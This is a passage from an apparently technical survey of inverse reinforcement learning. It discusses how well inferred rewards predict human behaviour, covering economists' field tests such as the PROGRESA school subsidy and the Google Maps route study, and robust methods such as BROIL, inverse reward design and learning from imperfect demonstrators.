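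The evidence against personal rewards is less complete than the table suggests. The models chose only a ship's direction, but the ships differed mainly in speed. A ship's record may also mix the decisions of several captains, which makes a ship a poor stand-in for a person. The original implementation of the vessel-specific method predicted better than any method in the table, at −1.29. But new policies trained on its reward reached their destinations only 35% of the time, with large differences between training runs, compared with 59% for both neural networks in the table.

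### When one reward serves everyone

Shared rewards have also worked for individual people in narrow physical tasks. *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that weights learned from one person's arm movements closely predicted a second person's movements. The researchers call this test preliminary, and the predictions missed some of the variation in joint speed. Personal preference may affect reaching less than it affects the choice of road, because people's arms are built alike.

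*Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (Morales and Ferreri, 2026) reports a larger test. Ten pairs of people who knew each other drove small single-seat vehicles through office corridors for 409 minutes while talking. The researchers fitted one set of reward weights to nine pairs and tested it on the tenth, leaving out each pair in turn. At each instant, a program generated possible moves and ranked them by the fitted reward. The driver's actual move had an average rank of 0.898, where 1 is the best rank and 0.5 is chance. The averages for individual pairs ranged from 0.848 to 0.934.

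| Weights | Log-likelihood | Typical probability given to the driver's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | −4.774 | 0.8% |
| Equal weights on all features | −3.786 | 2.3% |
| Fitted to the other nine pairs | −3.360 | 3.5% |
| Fitted to all ten pairs | −3.346 | 3.5% |

Predictions were almost as good for pairs left out of the fitting, so the weights do seem to hold for people outside the data. But equal weights already gave about 70% of the improvement over guessing, so that share came from choosing sensible features rather than from IRL. Morales and Ferreri also did not fit rewards to individual pairs for comparison, so personal weights might have done better still. The set-up limited how much the drivers could differ, since they were all told to ride side by side and the vehicles couldn't exceed 1.24 metres per second.

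The weights produced good rankings at single instants, but Morales and Ferreri still changed several of them for the final planner. The fit could not detect problems that build up over a whole run, such as the two vehicles swapping sides.

They also found a pooling error unrelated to differences between people. Each pair switched every few seconds between a close diagonal formation, about 0.65 metres apart sideways, and a wide one, about 1.41 metres apart. The fitted reward has a single preferred distance, so the automated vehicles settled at about 1.16 metres, between the two. Fitting a separate reward to each pair would not have corrected this, because all ten pairs used both formations.

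## Field tests of predictions made from inferred rewards

Most studies of real people so far checked an inferred reward against more behaviour of the same kind, such as another pair of drivers in the same corridors. A stricter test uses a change in people's circumstances. Researchers infer preferences from people the change hasn't reached, predict how others will respond to it, and compare the prediction with how they do respond. The test is strongest when a lottery decides who experiences the change, because the two groups then have the same preferences on average, and a bad forecast must come from the model or from chance. Economists have run most of these tests, using dynamic discrete choice models, which closely resemble maximum causal entropy IRL.

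### The Mexican school subsidy

In 1997, the Mexican government began an anti-poverty programme called PROGRESA, which paid poor rural families to keep their children in school. Payments started at 70 pesos a month in the third grade and rose to 225 for a boy and 255 for a girl in the ninth. Together with some aid for infants and small children, they came to about a quarter of an average family's income. To measure the programme's effect, the government chose 320 of 506 villages at random to receive it from autumn 1998 and kept the other 186 as controls.

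Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, used the experiment to test a model of how couples decide whether to have another child and whether each existing child goes to school, works for pay or stays at home. They fitted the model to data on 1,362 control families from 1997 and 1998, and on 1,949 families in the programme villages from 1997, before the payments began. They did not use any data on what families did once they received the subsidy to fit the model.

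School was free, so nobody's past choices showed directly how families would respond to a change in its price. But a child at school gives up a wage, and wages differ between families. In Todd and Wolpin's simplified version of the model, parents choose school if they value the year there more than the wage. If this value follows a bell curve with average a and standard deviation σ, the share of children at school is

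Φ((a + b − w) ÷ σ),

where w is the wage, b is the subsidy, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a number. Paying 2,000 pesos for attendance therefore has the same effect as cutting the child's wage by 2,000. Suppose half of children attend where the wage is 8,000 pesos a year, and 69% attend where it is 7,000. Then a is 8,000 and σ is 2,000, and a subsidy of 2,000 should raise attendance in the first place from 50% to 84%. Wages also give the reward a scale in pesos, which most behavioural data leave open.

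The full model is much larger. Couples plan until the woman is 59, and each family belongs to one of three hidden types with different tastes and earning power. Only about 8% of children aged 12 to 15 worked for pay, so the model had to estimate the wages that other families turned down. The estimated average offer was about a third of what working children earned.

### How close the forecast came

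The model predicted school attendance under the subsidy to within one percentage point. It forecast that 74.9% of girls and 77.1% of boys aged 12 to 15 would attend, and the actual rates were 74.4% and 76.3%. But a forecast can match attendance under the subsidy and still overestimate the subsidy's effect, if it underestimates attendance without the subsidy. For boys in the control villages in 1998, the model predicted 68.8% attendance, while the actual rate was 72.5%.

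The next table compares the effects in percentage points. The ranges arise because Todd and Wolpin calculated effects for several groups of families.

| Effect on attendance at ages 12 to 15 | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment: programme villages minus control villages, 1998 | 7.9 | 3.8 |
| Experiment: programme villages, 1998 minus 1997 | 11.5 | 6.8 |
| Experiment: change in programme villages minus change in control villages | 10.3 | 3.1 |
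| Model: predicted attendance with the subsidy minus actual attendance without it | 6.4 to 10.1 | 7.7 to 10.8 |
| Model: predicted attendance with the subsidy minus predicted attendance without it | 10.9 to 11.7 | 10.7 to 12.1 |

The forecast was good for girls but too high for boys. For boys, a forecast of no effect would have been closer on two of the three experimental measures. The model also predicted attendance poorly for children aged 13 to 15 who had finished primary school but were behind for their age. It predicted 58.7% for girls and 66.7% for boys, while the actual figures were 51.5% and 58.3%.

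Chance could explain the error for boys. The 1998 comparison of 262 boys in programme villages with 182 in control villages has a standard error of about 4 points, or more if boys from the same village behave alike, so the true effect could be anywhere from nothing to about 12 points. Todd and Wolpin studied only landless families, and they note that the experimental effects for boys were larger, and similar to those for girls, when families with land were included. This evidence makes the forecast look better, but the comparison is too imprecise to have caught a fairly large error. In the published version, *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (2006), Todd and Wolpin conclude that the predicted effects track the experimental ones.

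Todd and Wolpin also simulated policies that nobody had tried. In their simulations, the original subsidy adds 0.54 years to the average child's schooling. Ending the payments for the third to fifth grades, which nearly all children attend anyway, and raising those for later grades by 43% would add another 0.11 to 0.14 years at about the same cost. Giving families 5,000 pesos a year with no conditions would achieve about a fifth of the original effect at nine times the cost.

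The experiment supports these long-term results much less than it supports the forecast for girls, because it tested one payment schedule over a short period. When the model simulated families from marriage onward, its attendance rates for 12- to 15-year-olds were 6 to 10 percentage points too low even without a subsidy. It also predicted that the subsidy would barely change the number of children per family (4.28 instead of 4.24), a prediction that a two-year experiment could not test.

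### Housing, pensions and careers

In *The Best of Both Worlds*, a survey of such work, Todd and Wolpin (2023) trace the design to a 1985 study by Wise. An American experiment had offered rent subsidies to randomly chosen low-income families. Wise fitted a model of housing demand to the control families alone, used it to forecast the effect of the subsidy, and compared the forecast with the effect in the experiment. Todd and Wolpin know of no other use of the design until their own study about two decades later.

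Other researchers have tested predictions against policy changes that were not assigned by lottery. Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise (1992) studied a firm whose pension plan rewarded workers for staying until 55 and then leaving before 65. In 1982, the firm offered workers over 55 a bonus to retire. The researchers fitted models to earlier data and forecast how many would leave. A model of forward-looking workers forecast the response better than a probit, a standard statistical model of yes-or-no outcomes. The study had no control group, so other changes in 1982 could have made either forecast more or less accurate.

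Keane and Wolpin (1997) tested forecasts over a longer period but without a policy change. They fitted a model of career choice to young men aged 16 to 26, then forecast the occupations of men aged 27 to 44. Their model was more accurate than a statistical model for white-collar work but less accurate for blue-collar work. A version in which the men ignored the future gave implausible forecasts, which supports the assumption that people plan ahead. Todd and Wolpin consider this a fairly weak way to choose between models, since occupations follow strong age trends and the models build those trends in. Still, the comparison with a statistical model is valuable, and the PROGRESA test did not include one.

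Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2012) forecast in the opposite direction, using people who had experienced a change to predict the behavior of people who had not. In 60 schools chosen at random from 120 in rural India, teachers' pay depended on how many days they attended, as proved by dated photographs. The researchers fitted a model to these teachers and accurately predicted attendance in the other schools, where pay was flat. Two versions of the model predicted about equally well, so the experiment did not show which one better described the teachers' preferences.

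### Forecasts that failed

Choi (2018) studied welfare reforms in Minnesota and Vermont. Under the old rules, which still applied to the control groups, people lost a dollar of benefits for each dollar they earned. The new rules reduced this to 62 cents in Minnesota and 75 cents in Vermont. Choi fitted six versions of a model to the Minnesota control group, and some matched its working hours and use of welfare very well. The forecasts were poor in both states. According to Todd and Wolpin's survey, the Minnesota reform substantially reduced working hours, but the models predicted either a small fall or a rise. In Vermont, they predicted an increase in welfare use that didn't happen.

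A model can also fail because it treats several people as one. Angelucci and Attanasio (2013) studied PROGRESA's later expansion into cities. Food usually takes up a smaller share of spending as families get richer, so a standard demand model predicted that the cash would lower this share, but the share rose. The programme paid women, and the researchers suspected that the money had given them more say over what their families bought. The model's estimates stayed stable for households headed by single women, who had no partner to bargain with, which supports this explanation.

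Lise, Seitz and Smith (2015) fitted a model of job search to the control groups of a Canadian experiment that topped up the wages of long-term welfare recipients who found full-time work. The model closely matched how many people moved into work in British Columbia but predicted too many moves in New Brunswick. To match the New Brunswick data after the forecast failed, the researchers had to assume, perhaps correctly, that looking for a job took more effort there.

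Galiani and Pantano (2021), in *Structural Models*, explain why a model that predicts well in one population may not predict well in another. Suppose that, according to a model, half of a population strongly dislikes work and the other half doesn't mind it. If another population has a different mix, its response to the same policy will differ, even if the model describes each type of person perfectly. Predictions for the same population in a later year can also fail if everybody's tastes shift in the meantime. Observable characteristics such as education can help with the first problem only if they account for the differences in taste.

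The published record probably makes these forecasts look more reliable than they are. Todd and Wolpin's survey lists two dozen studies in its tables, and half of them test a model on data that wasn't used to fit it. Todd and Wolpin report that eight of these twelve forecasts succeeded, two failed, and the Canadian one succeeded in one province. They don't say whether the twelfth succeeded. Researchers can choose whether to attempt such a test, and if a model fails, they can revise it before anyone else sees it. Choi's study shows that clear failures do get published, but nobody knows how many go unpublished.

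Researchers have also often seen the results before making their forecast. In 2000, for example, Todd co-wrote an evaluation of PROGRESA's effect on enrolment, two years before the first version of the test. This may not have influenced the model, but a forecast recorded before the results were known would remove the doubt. McFadden and colleagues made such a forecast in the 1970s, when they predicted demand for San Francisco's BART railway before it opened.

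### Whether to hold data back

Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago (2010) also studied PROGRESA, in *Education Choices in Mexico*, but they estimated their model using data from villages both with and without the subsidy. They therefore could not use either group for an independent test.

The main argument for holding data back is that researchers adjust their models until they fit. Todd and Wolpin chose the form of their families' reward function partly by how well it fitted. After enough adjustments, a good fit is weak evidence, and the usual standard errors are too small because they ignore the versions researchers tried and dropped. A forecast of unseen data is harder to improve by such adjustments. Galiani and Pantano stress that the held-out people should have faced different incentives. Machine-learning researchers usually set aside a random sample, which tests only whether a model can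 predict behavior under the same incentives.

Schorfheide and Wolpin (2016) gave this argument a formal basis. They imagine a policymaker who hires two modellers and rewards them for fit. Modellers who see all the data can tailor their starting assumptions to it and so overstate how well their models do. Withholding some of the data makes their estimates less precise but their claims easier to check. In a numerical example, the policymaker did best by withholding half the data and giving the modellers only the treatment group or only the control group. The best share to withhold depends on how much the modellers would otherwise tailor their models.

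Todd and Wolpin acknowledge in their survey that, without such tailoring, there is no rigorous reason to hold data back, because standard statistical methods already penalise models for unnecessary complexity. Holding data back can also seriously weaken a model, because some preferences are visible only among people who have experienced a programme. If people feel ashamed to claim welfare, for example, some who are entitled to it won't apply. Data from a place without welfare don't show this, so a model fitted there will predict too many claims. A similar problem could affect the PROGRESA forecast, which assumes that parents treat a peso of subsidy like a peso of their child's wages. Attanasio and colleagues could let the two have different effects because they had seen how families responded to the subsidy.

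Researchers can sometimes avoid this problem by fitting the model to the treatment group and predicting the control group, as Duflo and colleagues did. They can also run the test first and then refit the model to all the data. When Lise and colleagues did this in Canada, the estimates changed for New Brunswick, where the forecast had failed, but not for British Columbia. The change was a second sign that something was wrong in New Brunswick.

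### Predicting routes on the same roads

The largest applications of IRL have been tested on an easier task, predicting more choices under the same conditions. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2024) fitted rewards to 110 million trips and tested them on 10 million others. The two sets came from different days in the same two weeks, so the roads and conditions were nearly the same.

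The reported gain of 16 to 24% is a relative increase in how often the recommended route exactly matched the one a traveller took. The baseline system estimates journey times and adds hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. The table also gives the average overlap, which is the number of road segments in both routes divided by the number in either.

| | Fastest route | Hand-tuned penalties | IRL |
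|---|---|---|---|
| Cars worldwide, exact match | 38.9% | 42.8% | 49.6% |
| Cars worldwide, overlap | 65.4% | 69.1% | 72.1% |
| Two-wheelers in test cities, exact match | 45.1% | 44.8% | 55.6% |
| Two-wheelers in test cities, overlap | 70.5% | 71.5% | 75.9% |

For cars, the 16% gain is an increase of 6.8 percentage points in exact matches and 3 points in overlap. The 24% gain is for two-wheelers such as mopeds and scooters, which the researchers tested only in a small set of cities.

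These are solid improvements in prediction, but it's less clear how much they reflect travellers' preferences. The trips came from people using turn-by-turn navigation, so some may have followed the app's suggestion. The reward function also has a separate number for each stretch of road, which can capture anything that makes a road more or less popular. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked one road as private because of a gate that is always open, and the fitted reward included a large bonus for that road to cancel the mistake. The bonus improves the route, but it reflects an error in the map rather than a preference for passing the gate.

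Much of the gain over hand-tuned penalties depended on giving each stretch of road its own reward value. In nine test cities, routes planned with hand-tuned penalties matched 42.7% of car trips. IRL with a weighted sum of road features matched 45.5%, and giving each stretch its own value raised this to 49.3%. Combining these values with a neural network raised it to 50.3%.

The choice of behavioural model made little difference. With the same combined reward, Bayesian IRL matched 49.9% of car trips, maximum entropy IRL 50.1% and Barnes and colleagues' method 50.3%. These methods can infer different rewards from the same choices, but a score based on matching routes barely distinguishes them.

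Barnes and colleagues also tested rewards outside the regions where they were learned. A reward learned in Barcelona was 9.1% less accurate in Syracuse than one learned locally, while a reward learned in Syracuse was only 0.2% less accurate in Barcelona than the local one. The researchers attribute such losses to local preferences. Differences in the roads could also contribute, since driving in a city with few hills provides little evidence of how much its drivers dislike them.

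These scores don't measure whether users were better off. A route counts as correct if it matches what the traveller did, even if the traveller was lost or would have preferred another road. Google could measure the benefit by giving the new routes to randomly chosen users and comparing these users with the rest on journey time, satisfaction and how often they ignored the advice.

The 2008 study of Pittsburgh taxi drivers also tested predictions only on other trips under the same conditions, with no new tolls or road closures. Its success is evidence that the method captures regular habits, which are informative because taxi drivers know their city well. But those habits may also reflect passengers' requests, so the inferred reward may not be the driver's own.

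### From good forecasts to what people value

A table of how often drivers take each turn may predict next week's traffic very well without any account of what drivers want. Forecasting the response to a subsidy is harder because it requires an estimate of how people trade money against other things. Even with that estimate, different accounts of what people value can give the same forecast.

Rewards that differ only by shaping give the same predictions about a toll of known size. A school subsidy is close to such a toll, except that families receive the money, and the comparison is stronger because Todd and Wolpin estimated that families valued each extra peso almost equally. The PROGRESA experiment could therefore reveal a wrong behavioural model or a wrong value for money, but it could hardly help to choose between rewards that differ only by shaping.

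Mistaken beliefs create another ambiguity. In the simplified school example, parents act as if a year of school is worth 8,000 pesos on average. Suppose they would value it at 11,000 if they knew how much it raised their children's later earnings. The model would still forecast the effect of any subsidy correctly, because parents would respond according to what they believe. But if a campaign told them the true effect on earnings, attendance would rise from 50% to 93%, while the model would predict no change. A government that used the 8,000 figure to decide whether a school was worth its cost would undervalue each year by 3,000 pesos.

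The studies of PROGRESA also differ on whose reward the choices reveal. Todd and Wolpin assume that parents weigh the whole family's interests, while Attanasio and colleagues treat each child separately and leave out the interests of parents and siblings. Yet both models predict large gains from moving money to older children, and they give similar forecasts for doubling the subsidy, as Todd and Wolpin point out in their survey. The forecasts are more credible because they don't depend on one set of assumptions, but for the same reason they provide little evidence of whether the choices reflect the parents' wishes or the child's.

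To learn more about what people value, researchers need to test a change for which rival accounts predict different responses. Miller, de Paula and Valente (2020) came close to this in a study of contraception in Mozambique. They asked 584 women how likely they thought pregnancy was with and without various methods, and found that the women underestimated the risk. Because the model included these beliefs separately from preferences, it could predict the effect of changing them. The researchers then told some of the women the real risk. Among those who had underestimated it, the share intending to use contraception rose by 4.4 percentage points, compared with a forecast of 4.8. A model that treated the women's mistake as a lack of interest in avoiding pregnancy would have predicted no response. However, these figures are for intentions, and some of the women may not have acted on them.

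## Methods that reduce or allow for error

The researchers in Mozambique separated women's beliefs from their preferences by asking the women what they believed. An analyst who has only a record of choices can't do that, and usually finds that many reward functions fit the record. The analyst can look for actions that would have acceptable results under all of these functions, or collect evidence that rules some of them out. If the behavioural model is in doubt, the analyst can assume less about the person, which lowers the risk of ruling out the true reward function.

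### Choosing between plans when several rewards fit

Suppose an analyst has narrowed a commuter's reward function to three candidates, and a car has to choose between two plans. The table gives the total reward each plan would earn.

| | Candidate 1 (60% likely) | Candidate 2 (35%) | Candidate 3 (5%) | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 | 10 | −30 | 8 | −30 |
| Plan B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

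The car takes plan A if it maximises the average and plan B if it guards against the worst case. If it uses only the most probable candidate, it also takes A, but without considering the −30.

The average is easy to work with because a plan's total is a sum of rewards. The car can average the candidate reward functions into one and plan with that. McKinney and colleagues did much the same with five learned rewards, and the failures in their two-room grid disappeared.

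"Worst case" can mean the lowest total or the largest regret. Plan B is better by both measures here, and its largest regret is 6 compared with 34 for A. But if A scored −1 under candidate 3 instead of −30, its largest regret would be 5. A car that minimises the largest regret would then switch to A, while one that maximises the lowest total would stay with B.

None of these rules helps if the true reward function is missing from the table. If plan B crosses a high bridge that terrifies the commuter, but the analyst never recorded bridges, the cautious car will still take the bridge every day.

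### The average of every reward that fits

A real feasible set is infinite, so averaging over it requires a prior. Bayesian IRL usually uses a prior that treats all reward functions with values between −1 and 1 as equally plausible. Lazzati and Metelli proved that this prior, which looks neutral, favours some policies over others even without any data.

The road that splits into two lanes shows how this can happen. Suppose the rewards for the motorway, the first stretch of the back road and each lane are independent random numbers between −1 and 1, and there is no discounting. The commuter can always pick the better lane, so the back road is the best choice 64% of the time. The bias matters most when data are scarce. Once the analyst knows the policy exactly, the total weight the prior gives to the rewards that fit that policy no longer matters, only how it divides that weight among them.

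Lazzati and Metelli's own prior limits how good or bad a state can be, and how much worse one action can be than another, instead of limiting the rewards. It gives every policy the same total weight. For noisy demonstrators, it includes only policies that take each action with some minimum probability. They worked out the *centroid*, the average of all the reward functions that fit. Cao and colleagues' formula for the soft model expresses each of these functions as the log-policy reward plus terms that depend on some value function v. The prior gives v and −v equal weight, so those terms cancel and the centroid is the log-policy reward.

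This result is awkward because Fu and colleagues designed adversarial IRL to avoid that reward. In the version of the left-or-right example where B gives 0.1 per step, a car that plans with the centroid keeps going right after A and B swap places, although left is now better by 0.9. Lazzati and Metelli found the same problem in simulations. When they reversed the effect of every arrow action on a small grid, the new policies still tended to repeat the demonstrator's actions. If the demonstrator is assumed to be optimal, the centroid gives 1 for each demonstrated action and 0 for the alternatives in the same state.

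They acknowledge the earlier evidence of errors in new environments and offer the centroid to analysts who have no other information. Replaying the action suits someone who likes turning right for its own sake, and the original data can't distinguish that person from someone who wants to reach B. If the behavioural model is correct, planning with the centroid is optimal in the original environment. In a changed environment, it minimises average regret over the prior but doesn't guarantee low regret for any particular commuter.

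### The worst case

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, take the pessimistic approach. They measure how much ambiguity in a reward function could harm a particular use of it, then choose whatever performs best under the least favourable reward in the feasible set. Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, does this for problems that require judging which of two policies a person would prefer, with guarantees on how much data and how many computing steps it needs.

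Choosing a whole policy this way is harder. The feasible set is unbounded, so every policy can have infinite regret unless the analyst limits the size of the rewards, and the chosen limit affects the answer. In the original left-or-right example, suppose the analyst allows any potential at B between −10 and 10. After the swap, going left could lose up to 17 and going right up to 19. A car that minimises its largest expected loss goes left 53% of the time. With a limit of 100, it goes left 50.3% of the time, so it chooses left and right almost equally often even though the person prefers left.

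The calculation is also generally intractable for large problems, because it measures regret against each candidate reward's own best policy.

### A compromise between the average and the worst case

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, proposed a method called BROIL that maximises

λ × (average score) + (1 − λ) × (average score in the worst cases).

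The analyst chooses the weight λ and the share of cases that count as worst, usually 10% or less. The average over that share is the *conditional value at risk*, a measure from finance. For plan A, the worst 10% of cases are the 5% that score −30 and another 5% that score 10, so their average is −10.

| Share of cases that count as worst | Plan A's average in those cases | A beats B if λ is above |
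|---|---|---|
| 5% | −30 | 0.89 |
| 10% | −10 | 0.78 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.50 |

Brown and colleagues turned the problem into a linear programme, a standard type of optimisation that computers solve quickly. Problems with thousands of states took a few hundred seconds on a laptop.

In one test, a factory has to decide when to replace machine parts. Doing nothing costs little on average but occasionally leads to very large losses, and this risk grows as the machine ages. With λ = 1, the policy never replaces anything. With λ = 0, it sometimes replaces parts at intermediate ages and always does so in the oldest state. Policies with λ between 0 and 1 perform slightly worse on average but lose much less in the worst cases.

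Another test used a demonstration that crossed only white squares, which left the penalty for red ones unclear. The most cautious policy depended on how the researchers scored policies. When they used total reward, it crossed one red square, because the white squares on the way round might also carry a penalty. When they used the lead over the demonstrator, it avoided red squares entirely, because a large penalty for red would make it hard to beat a demonstrator who crossed none.

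BROIL outperformed maximum entropy IRL and a purely worst-case method in this second test. But Brown and colleagues scored all the policies on the same sampled reward functions that BROIL had used for planning, so the result shows that the optimisation works but not whether the samples resemble what anyone wants. They warn that BROIL "does not guarantee safety", because it allows only for uncertainty within the learned model of the demonstrator's reward. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the objective to continuous actions and unknown dynamics, but it depends on the posterior in the same way.

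### Looking for evidence that separates the candidates

Collecting more data, when possible, is better than relying on caution. Early active methods asked the demonstrator what they would do in particular states. This helps when the analyst is unsure of the policy there, but even a complete policy doesn't resolve the shaping ambiguity. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) instead describes a learner that chooses several environments and observes the demonstrator in each. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a method that also chooses environments one after another, for cases where the learner can't ask about individual states.

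The learner needs some way to rank the environments. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, study an engineer who writes a reward function by hand and revises it for each new environment the program proposes. The program picks the environment with the largest expected *information gain*:

(uncertainty about the true reward now) − (expected uncertainty after the engineer's next answer).

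Uncertainty here means entropy, which is highest when all candidates are equally likely. The program looks only one question ahead to keep the computation manageable.

The question with the highest information gain isn't always the most useful. For the three candidates above, a test of whether candidate 1 is true provides 0.97 bits of information, while a test of whether candidate 3 is true provides only 0.29 bits. But the test for candidate 1 never changes the decision, because plan A still averages 5 against B's 4 if candidate 1 is ruled out. The test for candidate 3 lets the car take A when it is safe and B when it isn't, which raises the expected score from 8 to 9.7. An analyst who knows how the reward will be used should therefore choose questions by their effect on the decision. Information gain makes more sense when the future uses are unknown.

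All of this assumes that the person wants the same things in every environment and answers as the behavioural model predicts. If that model is wrong, asking better questions can't correct it.

### Rewards written for one setting

Engineers often write reward functions themselves, and these can fail in new settings much as inferred ones do. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer who programs a robot to reach a target and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The engineer doesn't think of lava, so the reward function has no penalty for it, and the robot drives into lava when it encounters some.

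Their method treats the written reward as evidence of what the engineer wants, valid only for the environment the engineer had in mind. It assumes that

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × the true reward earned in the training environment),

where the robot earns that reward by following the written one, and β measures how good the engineer is at the job. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over true rewards. The exact calculation requires planning for every reward function the engineer might have written, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it. One approximation runs the written reward in the training environment, pretends that the resulting behaviour is a set of β expert demonstrations, and applies ordinary IRL.

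Suppose lava might be worth −10, 0 or 10 per square, with equal probability. The training environment has no lava, so all three values explain the written reward equally well and stay equally likely. The robot can reach a target by a path that costs 5 and crosses one square of lava, or by a detour that costs 7. The direct path scores −15, −5 or 5, for an average of −5, so a robot that maximises the average drives through the lava. Only a risk-averse robot takes the detour, which is why Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combine the inference with risk-averse planning.

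In their simulations, this combination did substantially better than following the written reward literally, even when the robot had no sensor for lava and had to detect unfamiliar terrain instead. It also coped when sensors that had always agreed in training gave conflicting readings, with one indicating grass and another indicating the target. The robot that followed the reward literally went to the squares with conflicting readings, while the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors recognised.

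Caution was certain to help in a test where the unfamiliar terrain was lava. Brown and colleagues object that a robot vacuum cleaner will clean badly if it avoids every new patch of red floor in case the floor is lava.

Later methods gather more evidence from the designer. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), designers write a separate reward for each environment and the program combines them. This took them less work and gave better results than writing one reward for all the environments. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the designer compares possible reward functions for a training environment. If that environment has no lava, the comparisons can't show what the designer thinks about lava. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) therefore has the designer keep answering questions as the robot meets new environments, and the robot plans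 cautiously in the meantime.

### Demonstrators whose environment works differently

Errors in the behavioural model are harder to deal with than ambiguity. Researchers have built more realistic models that include hyperbolic discounting or risk aversion, but Skalse and Abate doubt that any model will be free of misspecification outside very narrow domains. A complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would have to answer many of the main questions in cognitive science, so some recent methods try to work with weaker assumptions.

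Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, consider an expert whose environment works differently from the learner's, as when their cars handle differently. The learner knows its own dynamics but not the expert's. Suppose the expert always heads for a good place but skids into a bad one 10% of the time. If the learner's car never skids and the learner tries to visit each place as often as the expert did, it drives to the bad place on purpose 10% of the time.

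Viano and colleagues add an imaginary opponent who takes control with a fixed probability and makes the worst available move. The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. *Solve the game.* Find the learner's best policy against the opponent under the current reward.
2. *Count the visits.* Calculate how often the two of them together visit each state.
3. *Adjust the reward.* Raise it where they visit less often than the expert and lower it where they visit more often.

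The learner then acts without the opponent. In the skidding example, an opponent with a 10% chance of taking control explains all the visits to the bad place, and the learner always heads for the good place.

For standard maximum causal entropy IRL, they proved that the reward lost through the mismatch is at most

γRd ÷ (1 − γ)²,

where R is the largest possible reward and d is the greatest difference between the two sets of transition probabilities. If 5% of an action's outcomes go somewhere else, d is 0.1, and with γ = 0.9 the bound is 9R. A policy's total reward can only lie between −10R and 10R, so even this small mismatch could matter a great deal. The bound doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate's result that tiny errors in the dynamics can ruin an inferred reward. It covers the learner's performance in its own environment, for rewards that depend only on the state, and says nothing about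 using the reward elsewhere.

The general bound for the robust algorithm is looser. The evidence that the opponent helps comes from constructed examples like the skid and from simulated grids where an expert's moves had a random outcome up to 20% of the time. In the grids, the robust algorithm performed nearly as well as a policy computed from the true reward, while standard IRL got worse as the expert's environment became noisier. With little noise, the robust algorithm was sometimes slightly worse than standard IRL. The main results use the best of four opponent strengths for each case, and an analyst without the true reward couldn't choose as well. An opponent that is too weak leaves much of the original error.

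The expert still has to act optimally in their own environment. A commuter who misjudges how often traffic jams occur is making a different kind of error, which this method isn't designed to correct.

### Demonstrators who are not optimal

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that mistakes follow a formula such as the softmax rule. The analyst only states a limit on how much reward each demonstrator loses by acting imperfectly. Each demonstrator's feasible set contains the reward functions under which their loss stays within the limit, and the analyst keeps the reward functions that belong to every set.

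The commuter uses the motorway on 80% of days. With a noise scale of 1, the softmax rule puts the motorway's advantage at 1.39, so the commuter loses about 0.28 a day on average by sometimes taking the back road. An analyst who assumes only that the loss is no more than 0.28 can conclude that the advantage lies between −0.35 and 1.4. This conclusion is much weaker and doesn't settle which road is better, but it holds however the commuter's mistakes arise. If the analyst sets the limit too low, at 0.1, the range shrinks to between −0.125 and 0.5 and excludes the true value.

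Adding demonstrators can narrow the set of reward functions that fit the demonstrations, but never widens it. Kim and colleagues proved that this set approaches the one a perfect demonstrator would give if some mixture of the actual demonstrators' behaviour is close to optimal. This can happen even when every demonstrator is poor, provided their combined strengths cover enough of the task.

They tested the second possibility on a grid with 20 portals, where each simulated demonstrator knew how to use only one. For each learned reward, the table shows how far the truly optimal behaviour scored below the best possible score, so lower is better.

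| | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy IRL | 0.564 | 0.550 |
| Intersection of feasible sets | 0.389 | 0.043 |

Maximum entropy IRL hardly improved because it gives high rewards to common behaviour, and 19 of the 20 demonstrators walked past any given portal. In a test with a small language model, five demonstrators each knew one of five arithmetic tools. The reward learned from the intersection was higher for a correct answer than for a nearly correct one 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for maximum entropy IRL.

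A constant reward function would score a perfect 0 in the table, since all behaviour is optimal under it. The method avoids such rewards by choosing from the remaining reward functions the one under which the demonstrators most outperform a policy known to be bad. The analyst therefore has to supply an example of bad behaviour as well as the limits. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous ones and tightening them while monitoring performance, but performance is hard to monitor without an outside measure of success. The demonstrators must also want the same thing. If two drivers differ in their tastes rather than their skill, the intersection may contain neither driver's reward.

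### Demonstrators who are still learning

Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a limit on the reward lost by copying the latest choice of someone whose mistakes become negligible on average. With rewards between 0 and 1, a film recommender that copies a viewer in this way loses at most 1 more in total than the viewer loses while learning. If the viewer's early experiments with horror lose 10 units of reward over a year, the recommender loses at most 11.

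When a learner chooses noisily, the analyst uses the frequency of each choice over the whole record, so early mistakes count for less as the record grows. If the learner's average error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of time, the analyst's error bound shrinks at nearly the same rate, so halving it takes about four times as much data. The bound is also inversely proportional to the probability of the rarest choice, so it is ten times looser if the learner makes that choice 1% of the time rather than 10%.

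When choices have later consequences, this method recovers the values Q rather than the rewards, so its results can mislead a machine after the dynamics change, just as the log-policy reward can. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave finding rewards that still work in a new environment to future research. Their results are purely theoretical.

### Data, computation and caution

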